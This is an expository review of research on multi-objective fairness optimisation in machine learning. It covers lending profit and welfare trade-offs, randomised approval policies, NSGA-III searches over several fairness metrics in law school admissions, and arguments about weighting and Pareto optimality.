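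The lender's threshold depends on the loan. Suppose someone asks for 3,000 marks for two years at 10% simple interest a year, and a default would cost the lender half the loan. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected profit from approval is 600p − 1,500(1 − p), so the lender should approve if p is above 1,500 / 2,100 ≈ 0.71. Maximising accuracy is the special case in which gains and losses are equal, so the threshold is 0.5 for every loan.

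For a one-year loan the interest is only 300, and the threshold rises to 0.83. An applicant with a p of 0.75 should get the two-year loan but not the one-year loan, although approving both would be better for accuracy. Gupta and colleagues give a formula that varies the threshold by loan in this way. However, the policies they test use one threshold for everybody or one per group, so their search may not include the most profitable rule.

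### Moving a front from accuracy to profit

The three-band lending example shows how changing the objectives can change the front. The table adds the applicants' values to the earlier profit figures, in which a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 2. The Rawlsian score is the lower of the two welfare figures.

| Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit | Welfare in A | Welfare in B | Welfare gap |
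|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 49 | 4.03 | 1.42 | 2.61 |
| High | Top two | 43 | 4.03 | 2.80 | 1.23 |
| Top two | Top two | 37 | 5.41 | 2.80 | 2.61 |
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 | −0.67 | −0.46 | 0.21 |
| Top two | Everybody | −33 | 5.41 | 1.90 | 3.51 |
| Everybody | Everybody | −61 | 5.05 | 1.90 | 3.15 |

The mixed rule in the second row and the rules in the third, fifth and sixth rows made up the front for accuracy and equal opportunity. When the objectives are profit and welfare, the mixed rule dominates the other three under either score. The most profitable rule, in the first row, is on both new fronts but was not on the old one.

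Gupta and colleagues make the same comparison on German Credit. They find the Pareto front for accuracy and equal opportunity, then calculate the profit and welfare of the policies on it without changing them. These policies cover only a small region of the profit and welfare space, and many are dominated by policies optimised directly for profit and welfare.

How much profit the lender gave up for fairness depended on the planner's score. With a separate policy for each group, the lender could do well on the Rawlsian score and keep about 98% of the maximum profit. Under the egalitarian score, eliminating the gap left less than 75% of the maximum. A policy shared by both groups could not bring the gap close to zero without a large loss of profit.

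Similarly, in the three-band example, the mixed rule has the best Rawlsian score and keeps 43/49 = 88% of the maximum profit. The rule with the smallest egalitarian gap refuses everybody, which earns nothing and leaves both groups worse off. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) guards against such outcomes by first finding the policies for which no alternative is better for both groups, then choosing the fairest of them.

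### How the cost of a default changes the result

In the German Credit experiments, the lender loses only 1% of the loan when a borrower defaults. On the 3,000-mark loan, that is a loss of 30 marks, compared with 600 marks in interest if the borrower repays. Lending is therefore profitable whenever the probability of repayment, p, is above 0.05, so the most profitable policy is to approve almost everybody.

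This loss is very low. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, requires a bank that uses its own loss estimates to assume a loss of at least 5% on mortgages and 50% on unsecured revolving credit, such as credit cards. Hertweck and colleagues also use German Credit, but assume that the lender loses the whole loan on a default and earns 10% interest on a repaid one, so it needs a p of 0.91 to break even. They measure the welfare of the worse-off sex among people who would repay, and the lender loses money on most of their Pareto front.

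The assumed loss also determines where the lender's interests conflict with the applicants'. With a 1% loss, the lender wants to lend to people with p between 0.05 and 0.31, who would on average be worse off with the loan. If the lender loses the whole loan, it refuses many people who would benefit.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analyse lending in which a default costs the bank more than a repaid loan earns (4 or 10 times as much in their experiments). They prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average credit score, as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. Requiring equal selection rates across groups can lower the average, because the bank may have to lend to people who are likely to default. Under the German Credit assumptions of Gupta and colleagues, however, maximising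 profit can itself harm applicants.

The next table shows the three-band example with different costs of default, while a repaid loan still earns 1. The lender can approve a random share of a band, so it can close the egalitarian gap exactly.

| Cost of a default | Maximum profit | Share kept at the best Rawlsian score | Share kept with no egalitarian gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 108.7 | 93% | 73% |
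| 2 | 49 | 88% | 69% |
| 4 | 35 | 14% | 60% |

The first row has the same ratio of profit to loss as the two-year loan above, and its results resemble the 98% and 75% on German Credit. In the last row the order is reversed, and reaching the best Rawlsian score costs the lender much more than reaching equality. The best Rawlsian score requires lending to the middle band in group B, where loans now lose money. The lender can reach equality without those loans by approving only the high band in B and 22 of the 50 people in A's high band, which gives both groups a welfare of 1.42.

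Gupta and colleagues argue that their qualitative findings depend on structural properties of the utilities, such as symmetry, not on their precise magnitudes. But they use "symmetry" to mean the ratio of the gain from a repaid loan to the loss from a default, and changing that ratio in this example reverses the comparison between the two scores.

### When randomised policies extend the front

A deterministic policy approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Gupta and colleagues also test randomised policies, in which the chance of approval rises smoothly with the score h:

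chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(h − γ))).

Here γ is the score at which the chance is one half, and β determines how steeply the chance rises with the score. If γ is 0.5 and β is 10, a score of 0.4 gives a 27% chance and a score of 0.6 gives 73%. With a very large β, the policy is effectively a cut-off. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) had already defined a Pareto front for profit and welfare over randomised policies, but added up welfare over individuals instead of comparing groups.

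Choosing at random between two policies can fill a dent in the front, as it did for the three lending rules scored with weighted sums. This works for both of the planner's scores because each group's expected welfare is an average of its welfare under the two policies. The gap between the groups' expected welfares is therefore at most the average of the two policies' gaps, and the worst-off group's expected welfare is at least the average of their Rawlsian scores.

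From this, Gupta and colleagues conclude that randomised policies extend the front if and only if the deterministic front has such a dent. They state that the dent appears under the egalitarian score if the lender gains much more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one. Under the Rawlsian score, the lender's utilities must also be misaligned with those of at least one group, meaning that if the lender's utility is multiplied by the group's for each of the four outcomes, the products add up to a negative number.

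The reasoning about averages is sound, but the conditions are too simple. In the three-band example with a default cost of 2, the front for profit and the egalitarian gap consists of the first, second and fourth rules in the table of welfare figures, and it has no dent. Yet if the lender refuses each applicant with a probability of 85% and otherwise applies the mixed rule, the expected gap is zero and the profit is 6.3, which dominates refusing everybody. Group A is better off than group B under the mixed rule and worse off under refusal, so the differences cancel.

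A high ratio of profit to loss is not sufficient either. If the two groups have identical applicants, a shared policy produces no gap between them, and the front consists only of the most profitable cut-off, whatever the ratio. The proofs for the two scores argue informally from the ratio to the shape of the front and don't use the distribution of applicants' scores in each group. They also rely on a lemma that reverses the definition of convexity.

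The claim for randomised policies also seems to contradict Wilms and Heitz, although Heitz is an author of both papers. Their theorem states that a lender gains nothing by randomising if it knows p and can treat the groups separately. The apparent conflict may arise because Gupta and colleagues compare randomised policies only with lower thresholds, while the theorem also allows upper ones. The table uses a default cost of 0.05 and compares three ways to close the egalitarian gap while approving the top two bands in group B.

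| Policy in group A | Total profit |
|---|---|
| Approve 37 of the 50 people in the high band and nobody else | 68 |
| Give everybody a 61% chance of approval | 75 |
| Approve the middle and low bands, and 26 of the 50 in the high band | 79 |

The random policy beats the lower threshold, but the upper threshold in the last row beats both. Some of the benefit of randomising may therefore come from leaving upper thresholds out of the comparison. This cannot be the full explanation for German Credit, because the theorem also assumes the same utilities for everyone, while profit in German Credit depends on the size and length of the loan.

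### Results on five datasets

Gupta and colleagues tested the policies on two synthetic datasets and three real ones: German Credit, 98,859 loan applications from Home Credit, and 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. For the real datasets, they trained a neural network to estimate the probability of a good outcome, then left it unchanged. They tried 100 cut-offs and ten values of β, kept the policies that were non-dominated on the training data, and re-evaluated them on test data.

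The table shows the test hypervolume, scaled so that 1 is the area up to an ideal point with the best observed value on both objectives. Each cell gives the result for deterministic policies, then the result for randomised ones.

| Dataset | Egalitarian, shared | Egalitarian, by group | Rawlsian, shared | Rawlsian, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26, 0.48 | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.87 |
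| Synthetic hiring | 0.25, 0.47 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| German Credit | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.63, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Home Credit | 0.01, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.95 |

Randomising made almost no difference under the Rawlsian score. Under the egalitarian score, it improved shared policies considerably on three datasets, but separate cut-offs for each group helped much more. Even without randomising, policies with separate cut-offs had a larger egalitarian hypervolume than randomised shared policies on every dataset. Randomising is therefore most useful to a lender that cannot legally treat the groups differently.

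The German Credit results are the least reliable, both because of the faults in the dataset and because the network overfitted. It was 98% accurate on the training data but 72% accurate on the test data, barely better than approving everybody. Its training scores were therefore a poor guide to new applicants' probabilities, although the method assumes that scores are well calibrated. For shared policies under the egalitarian score, randomising raised the unscaled hypervolume from 421 to 815 on the training data, but by only 5% on the test data.

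A further run on German Credit assumed that women gain more than men from a repaid loan. Randomising still raised the hypervolume, from 0.47 to 0.52 for shared policies and from 0.92 to 0.97 for group-specific policies, so its advantage did not depend on the two groups gaining equally.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the ratio of profit to loss on the synthetic credit data. Under the egalitarian score, the benefit of randomising grew with the ratio. Under the Rawlsian score, randomising clearly helped only when the lender's and applicants' utilities were misaligned. Randomising improved neither score when a good loan earned no more than a bad one lost. This is the case for all the lenders in the papers by Hertweck and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, so the experiment gives them little reason to randomise.

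Randomising also means that two identical applicants can get different decisions. Gupta and colleagues reply that institutions already use lotteries to break ties, and that a smooth curve avoids treating people just above and just below a cut-off completely differently. They suggest randomising only for applicants whose outcomes are very uncertain.

### Who chooses the utilities

Profit can often be estimated from a lender's accounts, but welfare has no such records. Hertweck and colleagues propose that experts and representatives of the applicants agree on the welfare values, which only need to be right relative to one another. They acknowledge that comparing well-being between people is difficult, and that experts' values may not match what applicants want. They use +10, −5, −1 and 0 as an example for a hypothetical bank, but Gupta and colleagues reuse these values for two of their datasets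 and multiply them by ten for a third.

The values for MIMIC-III, where the decision is whether to put a patient on a ventilator, show how much can depend on such a choice. For patients, survival is worth 100 with or without ventilation, while death is worth −40 with it and −20 without. The model also assumes that ventilation does not change a patient's chance of survival. Ventilation can therefore never benefit a patient in this model, and the best policy for patients is to ventilate nobody. Gupta and colleagues say that they chose these values to produce meaningful trade-offs, so the resulting trade-off is not evidence that hospitals face one.

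Replacing accuracy and error rates with profit and welfare therefore turns the choice of objectives into a choice of utilities. Gupta and colleagues accept that utilities may be contested or badly estimated, and recommend involving the people affected and testing other values. They defend the framework because it makes explicit the assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in a trained model. Hertweck and colleagues similarly argue that people who do not specify utilities still choose them implicitly. Using accuracy, for example, implies that a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns, and using demographic parity implies that a loan is worth as much to someone who defaults as to someone who repays.

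This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that accuracy is neutral. A doctor can see what is wrong with the four values for ventilation, but nothing in an accuracy figure shows that it also depends on how outcomes are valued. Readers can still miss assumptions that are stated, though. Gupta and colleagues report the 98% and 75% results at the start of their paper but give the 1% loss on default only in an appendix. Showing the front for several default costs side by side would let readers see whether the comparison between the Rawlsian and egalitarian scores holds as the cost changes.

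## Optimising several fairness metrics at once: law school admissions

A practitioner who is unsure which fairness metric to use could put all the candidates into one search and decide after seeing the trade-offs. Robertson and colleagues propose doing this in three stages:

1. Search for a Pareto front with a performance metric and every fairness metric that might matter, without giving them weights.
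2. Use the front to find out which metrics conflict and how the conflict could affect people, then agree on weights.
3. Choose the model on the front with the lowest weighted sum of error and unfairness.

The usual alternative is to set a limit for each metric before the search, such as a gap of at most 0.05. Robertson and colleagues object that this assumes people already know which metrics matter and what values a model can reach.

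### How NSGA-III uses reference directions

NSGA-II's crowding distance works poorly with more than two objectives. On a two-objective front, sorting the models by accuracy also sorts them by fairness gap, so a model has the same neighbours on both. With three objectives, a model can have different close neighbours on each. Its crowding distance is then small, so the search may drop it even though no other model resembles it overall. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) links the algorithm's inefficiency on many-objective problems to the loss of this shared ordering.

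NSGA-III still ranks models by dominance and keeps whole ranks until the next one no longer fits. To choose models from that rank, it follows a procedure set out in *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III* (2025):

1. Rescale every objective so that 0 is the best value and 1 the worst.
2. Spread reference points evenly over the combinations of coordinates that add up to 1. With three objectives and steps of ¼, there are 15 points, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The line from (0, 0, 0) through each point is a reference direction.
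3. Assign each model to the nearest direction.
4. Count the models already selected for each direction. Add a model from the direction with the lowest count, and repeat until the population is full.

Each direction represents one way of dividing the losses among the objectives. Suppose a model has rescaled values of 0.2 for error, 0.7 for the demographic parity gap and 0.1 for individual unfairness, so that its nearest direction goes through (¼, ¾, 0). If the search has already selected three models for that direction and none for (¼, 0, ¾), it will first look for a model near the second direction, which is weak on individual fairness.

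### Five objectives against two

Robertson and colleagues used NSGA-III to optimise F1 and their four fairness metrics together. They ran it ten times on each of the 15 combinations of dataset and model family, for 150 runs in total. Each run could train 1,000 models, as in the two-objective searches, but the population was 42 instead of 20, which allows about 24 generations instead of 50.

If a search could try every model, adding objectives would never remove a trade-off. A model on the front for F1 and demographic parity can drop off the five-objective front only if another model matches it on those two metrics and beats it on another objective. But a search of 1,000 models may be too small to cover the many trade-offs among five objectives.

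To test this, Robertson and colleagues calculated the hypervolume of each five-objective front using only F1 and a single fairness metric. They compared this with the hypervolume from the separate search on that pair. They found a correlation of 0.991 and conclude that the two approaches find similar fronts.

However, a correlation does not measure the size of the difference. If every five-objective hypervolume were 20% lower, the correlation would still be 1. Some datasets and metrics also allow larger hypervolumes than others under any reasonable search, which raises the correlation. The average and largest differences for each combination would be more informative. The appendix gives a few of these differences for random forests on COMPAS, where the five-objective search did 5% to 10% better on some metrics.

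If the differences are small elsewhere too, optimising all five objectives together saves considerable computation, because one run of 1,000 models replaces four. The five-objective front also contains compromises that the separate fronts lack. For random forests on Adult, it had many models between those that favoured individual fairness and those that favoured equal opportunity.

Robertson and colleagues also compared the five-objective fronts with exponentiated gradient reduction, a method that repeatedly retrains a model, changing the penalties for its errors, until the model meets a fairness limit. On four datasets, the five-objective search won all ten trials in 9 of 12 cases for demographic parity and 7 of 12 for equalised odds. But for random forests on Law School, the combination used in their admissions case, it lost all ten trials on both metrics. So the university in that case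 was choosing from a front that an existing method could improve on.

### A university and its diversity committee

The admissions case uses records from a study of US law school applicants between 1991 and 1997. A model admits the applicants it predicts will do well in their first year. Robertson and colleagues imagine a university that wants high academic standards and a large pool of applicants, and is wary of affirmative action, while its equality, diversity and inclusion committee wants a more diverse intake. The starting weights are 0.5 for F1 and 0.5 for demographic parity.

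Because the three group metrics hardly conflicted with one another on this dataset, Robertson and colleagues use demographic parity to represent them all. To see how the conflict with individual fairness affects applicants, they compare two models with similar error, one from the front for individual fairness and one from the front for demographic parity.

| | Individually fair model | Group-fair model |
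|---|---|---|
| Black applicants admitted | 8% | 13% |
| White applicants admitted (implied by the other rows) | 31% | 31% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The group-fair model admits more Black applicants without admitting a smaller share of White applicants. The extra admissions amount to 5% of all Black applicants, with qualified applicants making up 3 percentage points and unqualified applicants the other 2.

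Robertson and colleagues worry that if the unqualified 2% struggle, their results could seem to confirm that Black applicants are less able, and a future model trained on those results could discriminate more. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described this self-fulfilling prophecy in a 2012 critique of demographic parity. To reduce the risk, the two parties change the weights to 0.5 for F1, 0.2 for demographic parity and 0.3 for individual fairness. The model with the best weighted sum has an F1 of 0.7, and Robertson and colleagues report that it satisfies both parties.

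The applicant records and the trained models are real. The parties, their negotiation and their satisfaction are invented. Nobody observed students admitted by either model or retrained a model on their results. The case therefore illustrates how the method works, but is not evidence that it resolves disagreements or prevents the prophecy.

The figures do not show that the group-fair model increases the risk. Three fifths of the additional Black students it admits are qualified. If fewer than three fifths of the Black students the individually fair model admits are qualified, those the group-fair model admits are more likely to succeed on average. Comparing the positive predictive value for Black applicants under the two models would check this directly. The individual measure cannot check it, because it depends only on totals over both groups.

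Robertson and colleagues state in the main text that 1% of Black applicants are qualified, but their appendix implies 1 in 8. Only the second figure is possible, because the extra qualified applicants admitted by the group-fair model make up 3% of all Black applicants. Since 1 in 8 are qualified, the group-fair model admits about as many Black applicants as are qualified, while the individually fair model admits fewer.

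It is also unclear how good the final F1 of 0.7 is, because the study gives two different overall shares of qualified applicants. Admitting everybody would score 0.40 with the lower share and 0.68 with the higher one, so the chosen model may be barely better than admitting everybody.

### What additional objectives cost

As the number of objectives grows, one model is less likely to dominate another. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculate that if scores on m objectives are independent, one of two random solutions dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m−1), which is 1/2 for two objectives and 1/16 for five. On a family of artificial test problems, they found that less than 5% of solutions were non-dominated with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with twenty.

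The 16 lending rules show the same effect on a small scale. Each row of the table adds one objective to those above it.

| Objectives | Non-dominated rules |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and demographic parity | 2 |
| + equal opportunity | 4 |
| + equalised odds (average) | 4 |
| + individual fairness | 6 |
| + profit | 8 |

One of the eight rules in the last row rejects every applicant in group A and approves only those in the high band of group B. Its accuracy is 51.5%, and few lenders would consider using it.

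This makes it harder to distinguish good models from bad ones during the search. With independent scores, a random population of 42 would contain about 4 non-dominated models under two objectives and 25 under five. With five objectives, more than half the population would therefore start with rank 1, so dominance would do little to guide the search. Chance also matters more, because a model with a lucky score on any one of the five metrics can stay on the front.

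Calculating four fairness metrics instead of one takes little extra time, since all of them use the same predictions. Training enough models to cover the front takes much longer. With weights spaced in steps of one tenth, two objectives need 11 reference directions, but five need 1,001. That is more than the number of models in a whole run, so a population of 42 can only cover the five-objective front sparsely.

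These drawbacks are smaller when objectives overlap. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation between objectives makes dominance more likely. In the lending example, equalised odds added no rules. On the Law School dataset, Robertson and colleagues could probably have dropped two of the three group metrics, but they had to run the first searches to find this out.

### Reading and comparing fronts with many metrics

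Plotting a five-objective Pareto front two objectives at a time gives ten possible plots, none of which shows all the trade-offs. Robertson and colleagues suggest using triangular plots of three objectives at a time, then comparing individual models' decisions, as in the admissions case.

*A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) summarises a whole front with five indicators. It plots these on a radar chart, with one axis per indicator, and uses the enclosed area as an overall score. The framework accepts any number of metrics, but the computation needed for the indicators grows exponentially with that number.

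One test compared two systems that detect glaucoma in eye scans, one trained for fairness between genders and the other for fairness between races. It measured each system's accuracy and its equalised odds gaps for gender and race.

| Indicator | Trained for gender fairness | Trained for race fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Non-dominated models, relative to the system with more | 0.86 | 1.00 |
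| Share of the system's models that are non-dominated | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Evenness of spacing | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Average spread | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Radar area | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Özbulak and colleagues prefer the second system because its area is larger, although they also describe hypervolume as the more reliable indicator. The area mostly measures how many well-spaced models a system has, whether or not they are good. In one of their simulations, a system with eight non-dominated models has an area of 0.43 and a hypervolume of only 0.09. By the same formula, a system consisting of a single perfect model would have a smaller area, 0.25.

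They acknowledge that weighting the indicators equally may be unsuitable and suggest allowing different weights. Their framework can help a hospital compare two systems, but the hospital must still choose a model from the front.

### How weights bring back the choice of metric

Robertson and colleagues want to ask how to prioritise several fairness metrics instead of which one to use. The final weights still determine how much each metric counts, and a weight of zero excludes it. In the admissions case, equal opportunity and equalised odds have no separate weights.

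Weights can also be misleading. Suppose the two admissions models had the same F1. The group-fair model's parity gap is smaller by 0.05, which improves its weighted sum by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The individually fair model would score better only if its individual unfairness were lower by more than about 0.01 / 0.3 = 0.033. On this dataset, individual unfairness cannot exceed about 0.25, so it can contribute at most about 0.075 to the sum, while the parity gap can contribute up to 0.2. Unless the university rescales the metrics, individual unfairness may have less influence than the parity gap despite its larger weight.

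Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, faced the same choice with four objectives. They combined two pricing models with a small neural network and used NSGA-II to optimise its accuracy, group fairness, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness compares a customer's premium with the estimated premium if the customer's gender were different. From the front, they chose the model closest to the best value on every objective and farthest from the worst, giving counterfactual fairness a weight of 0.1 and the other objectives 0.3 each. On one motor insurance dataset, the chosen model beat one of its two component models on every objective except counterfactual fairness. Its median premium difference was −1.04, against 0.10 for the component model, so a regulator who cared most about counterfactual fairness might have preferred the component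 model.

*GESD* (2026) and *MESD* (2026) add the fairness of a model's explanations as a third objective, but they fix demographic parity as the only metric for the fairness of its decisions before the search starts.

One reply is that weights at least make priorities explicit and negotiable. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* builds eight fairness metrics from three choices:

- whether to compare group averages or individuals;
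- whether to accept existing differences in qualifications as legitimate or to treat them as a result of inequality;
- whether to include everybody or only people with a positive outcome.

Every metric is a ratio, where 1 means parity. Stakeholders assign a weight to each metric, and training then minimises the prediction loss minus λ times the weighted sum of the ratios. In two case studies, one party wants equal treatment of similarly qualified individuals and the other wants equal average predictions across groups.

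| Dataset | Weights: individual, group | Individual ratio | Group ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| COMPAS | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |
| MEPS (medical visits) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| MEPS (medical visits) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| MEPS (medical visits) | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

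Both parties can see how much they give up in a compromise. But the result depends on λ as well as the weights. With all the weight on the individual metric and a smaller λ, the COMPAS model reached an individual ratio of 0.83 and an accuracy of 94.3%, both better than in the first row. The COMPAS accuracies are suspiciously high compared with the 62% to 66% of the models Taufiq and colleagues plotted, so one of the features here may reveal the outcome.

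As in the admissions case, the stakeholders are hypothetical. The experiments weight at most two of the eight metrics at a time, so they do not show whether people can negotiate over all eight. Studies with real users are planned.

### Whether Pareto optimality can decide how to search

The university could build its priorities into the search from the start or apply them to a finished front. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, calls the first approach biased search and the second unbiased search. "Biased" here only means that priorities between the objectives, such as weights or limits, guide the search. A weighted sum is one example. Champion's example of unbiased search is Liu and Vicente's multi-gradient method, and the five-objective runs also fit the definition.

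Champion argues as follows:

1. The main aim of multi-objective optimisation is to find Pareto-optimal solutions.
2. Biased and unbiased searches both find such solutions reliably.
3. The aim therefore does not settle which kind of search to use, and other values have to justify the choice.

According to Champion, unbiased search tends to produce a denser front, which allows a more precise choice. It is also more efficient for mapping the whole front, though biased search is more efficient when people want only one solution. Unbiased search can also update a front as new data arrive, without starting again.

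The second premise is the weakest. Champion supports it with Liu and Vicente's comparison on Adult, where the multi-gradient method's front dominated the constraint-based method's in some regions when the sensitive attribute was gender, and the reverse was true in some regions when it was race. This suggests that neither method is better overall. But a dominated model is not Pareto-optimal, so each method missed part of the true front on one of the two problems.

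The argument could work with the weaker premise that both kinds of search get about equally close to the front. The evidence for this premise comes from convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one. Champion notes that Liu and Vicente could not make the comparison on non-convex problems because the constraint-based method did not produce good enough fronts. Training a neural network or tuning a random forest is usually non-convex. If one kind of search gets closer to the front on such problems, that is a reason to prefer it for finding Pareto-optimal solutions.

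The efficiency argument also depends on the number of objectives. Champion expects biased search to be inefficient with many objectives, because it needs a new run for each set of priorities. But unbiased search then has to spread its models over a much larger front. Once the university has chosen weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, it could use all 1,000 evaluations to minimise the weighted sum, and would probably find a better model for those weights. However, if it had done this with the original weights, it would not have discovered the conflict that led it to change them. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) similarly warns that a search that favours some objectives throughout can miss solutions that people would have preferred.

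Unbiased search is not neutral either, because its results depend on which objectives are chosen. In the five-objective runs, three of the four fairness metrics measure group fairness and one measures individual fairness, so a model has three ways to stay on the Pareto front through group fairness but only one through individual fairness.

Champion leaves open why Pareto optimality matters ethically, but suggests that decision-makers may owe it to the people affected to avoid any loss of accuracy or fairness that brings no gain on another objective. This duty becomes easier to meet as the number of objectives grows, and with six, a lender could meet it by refusing everyone in group A.
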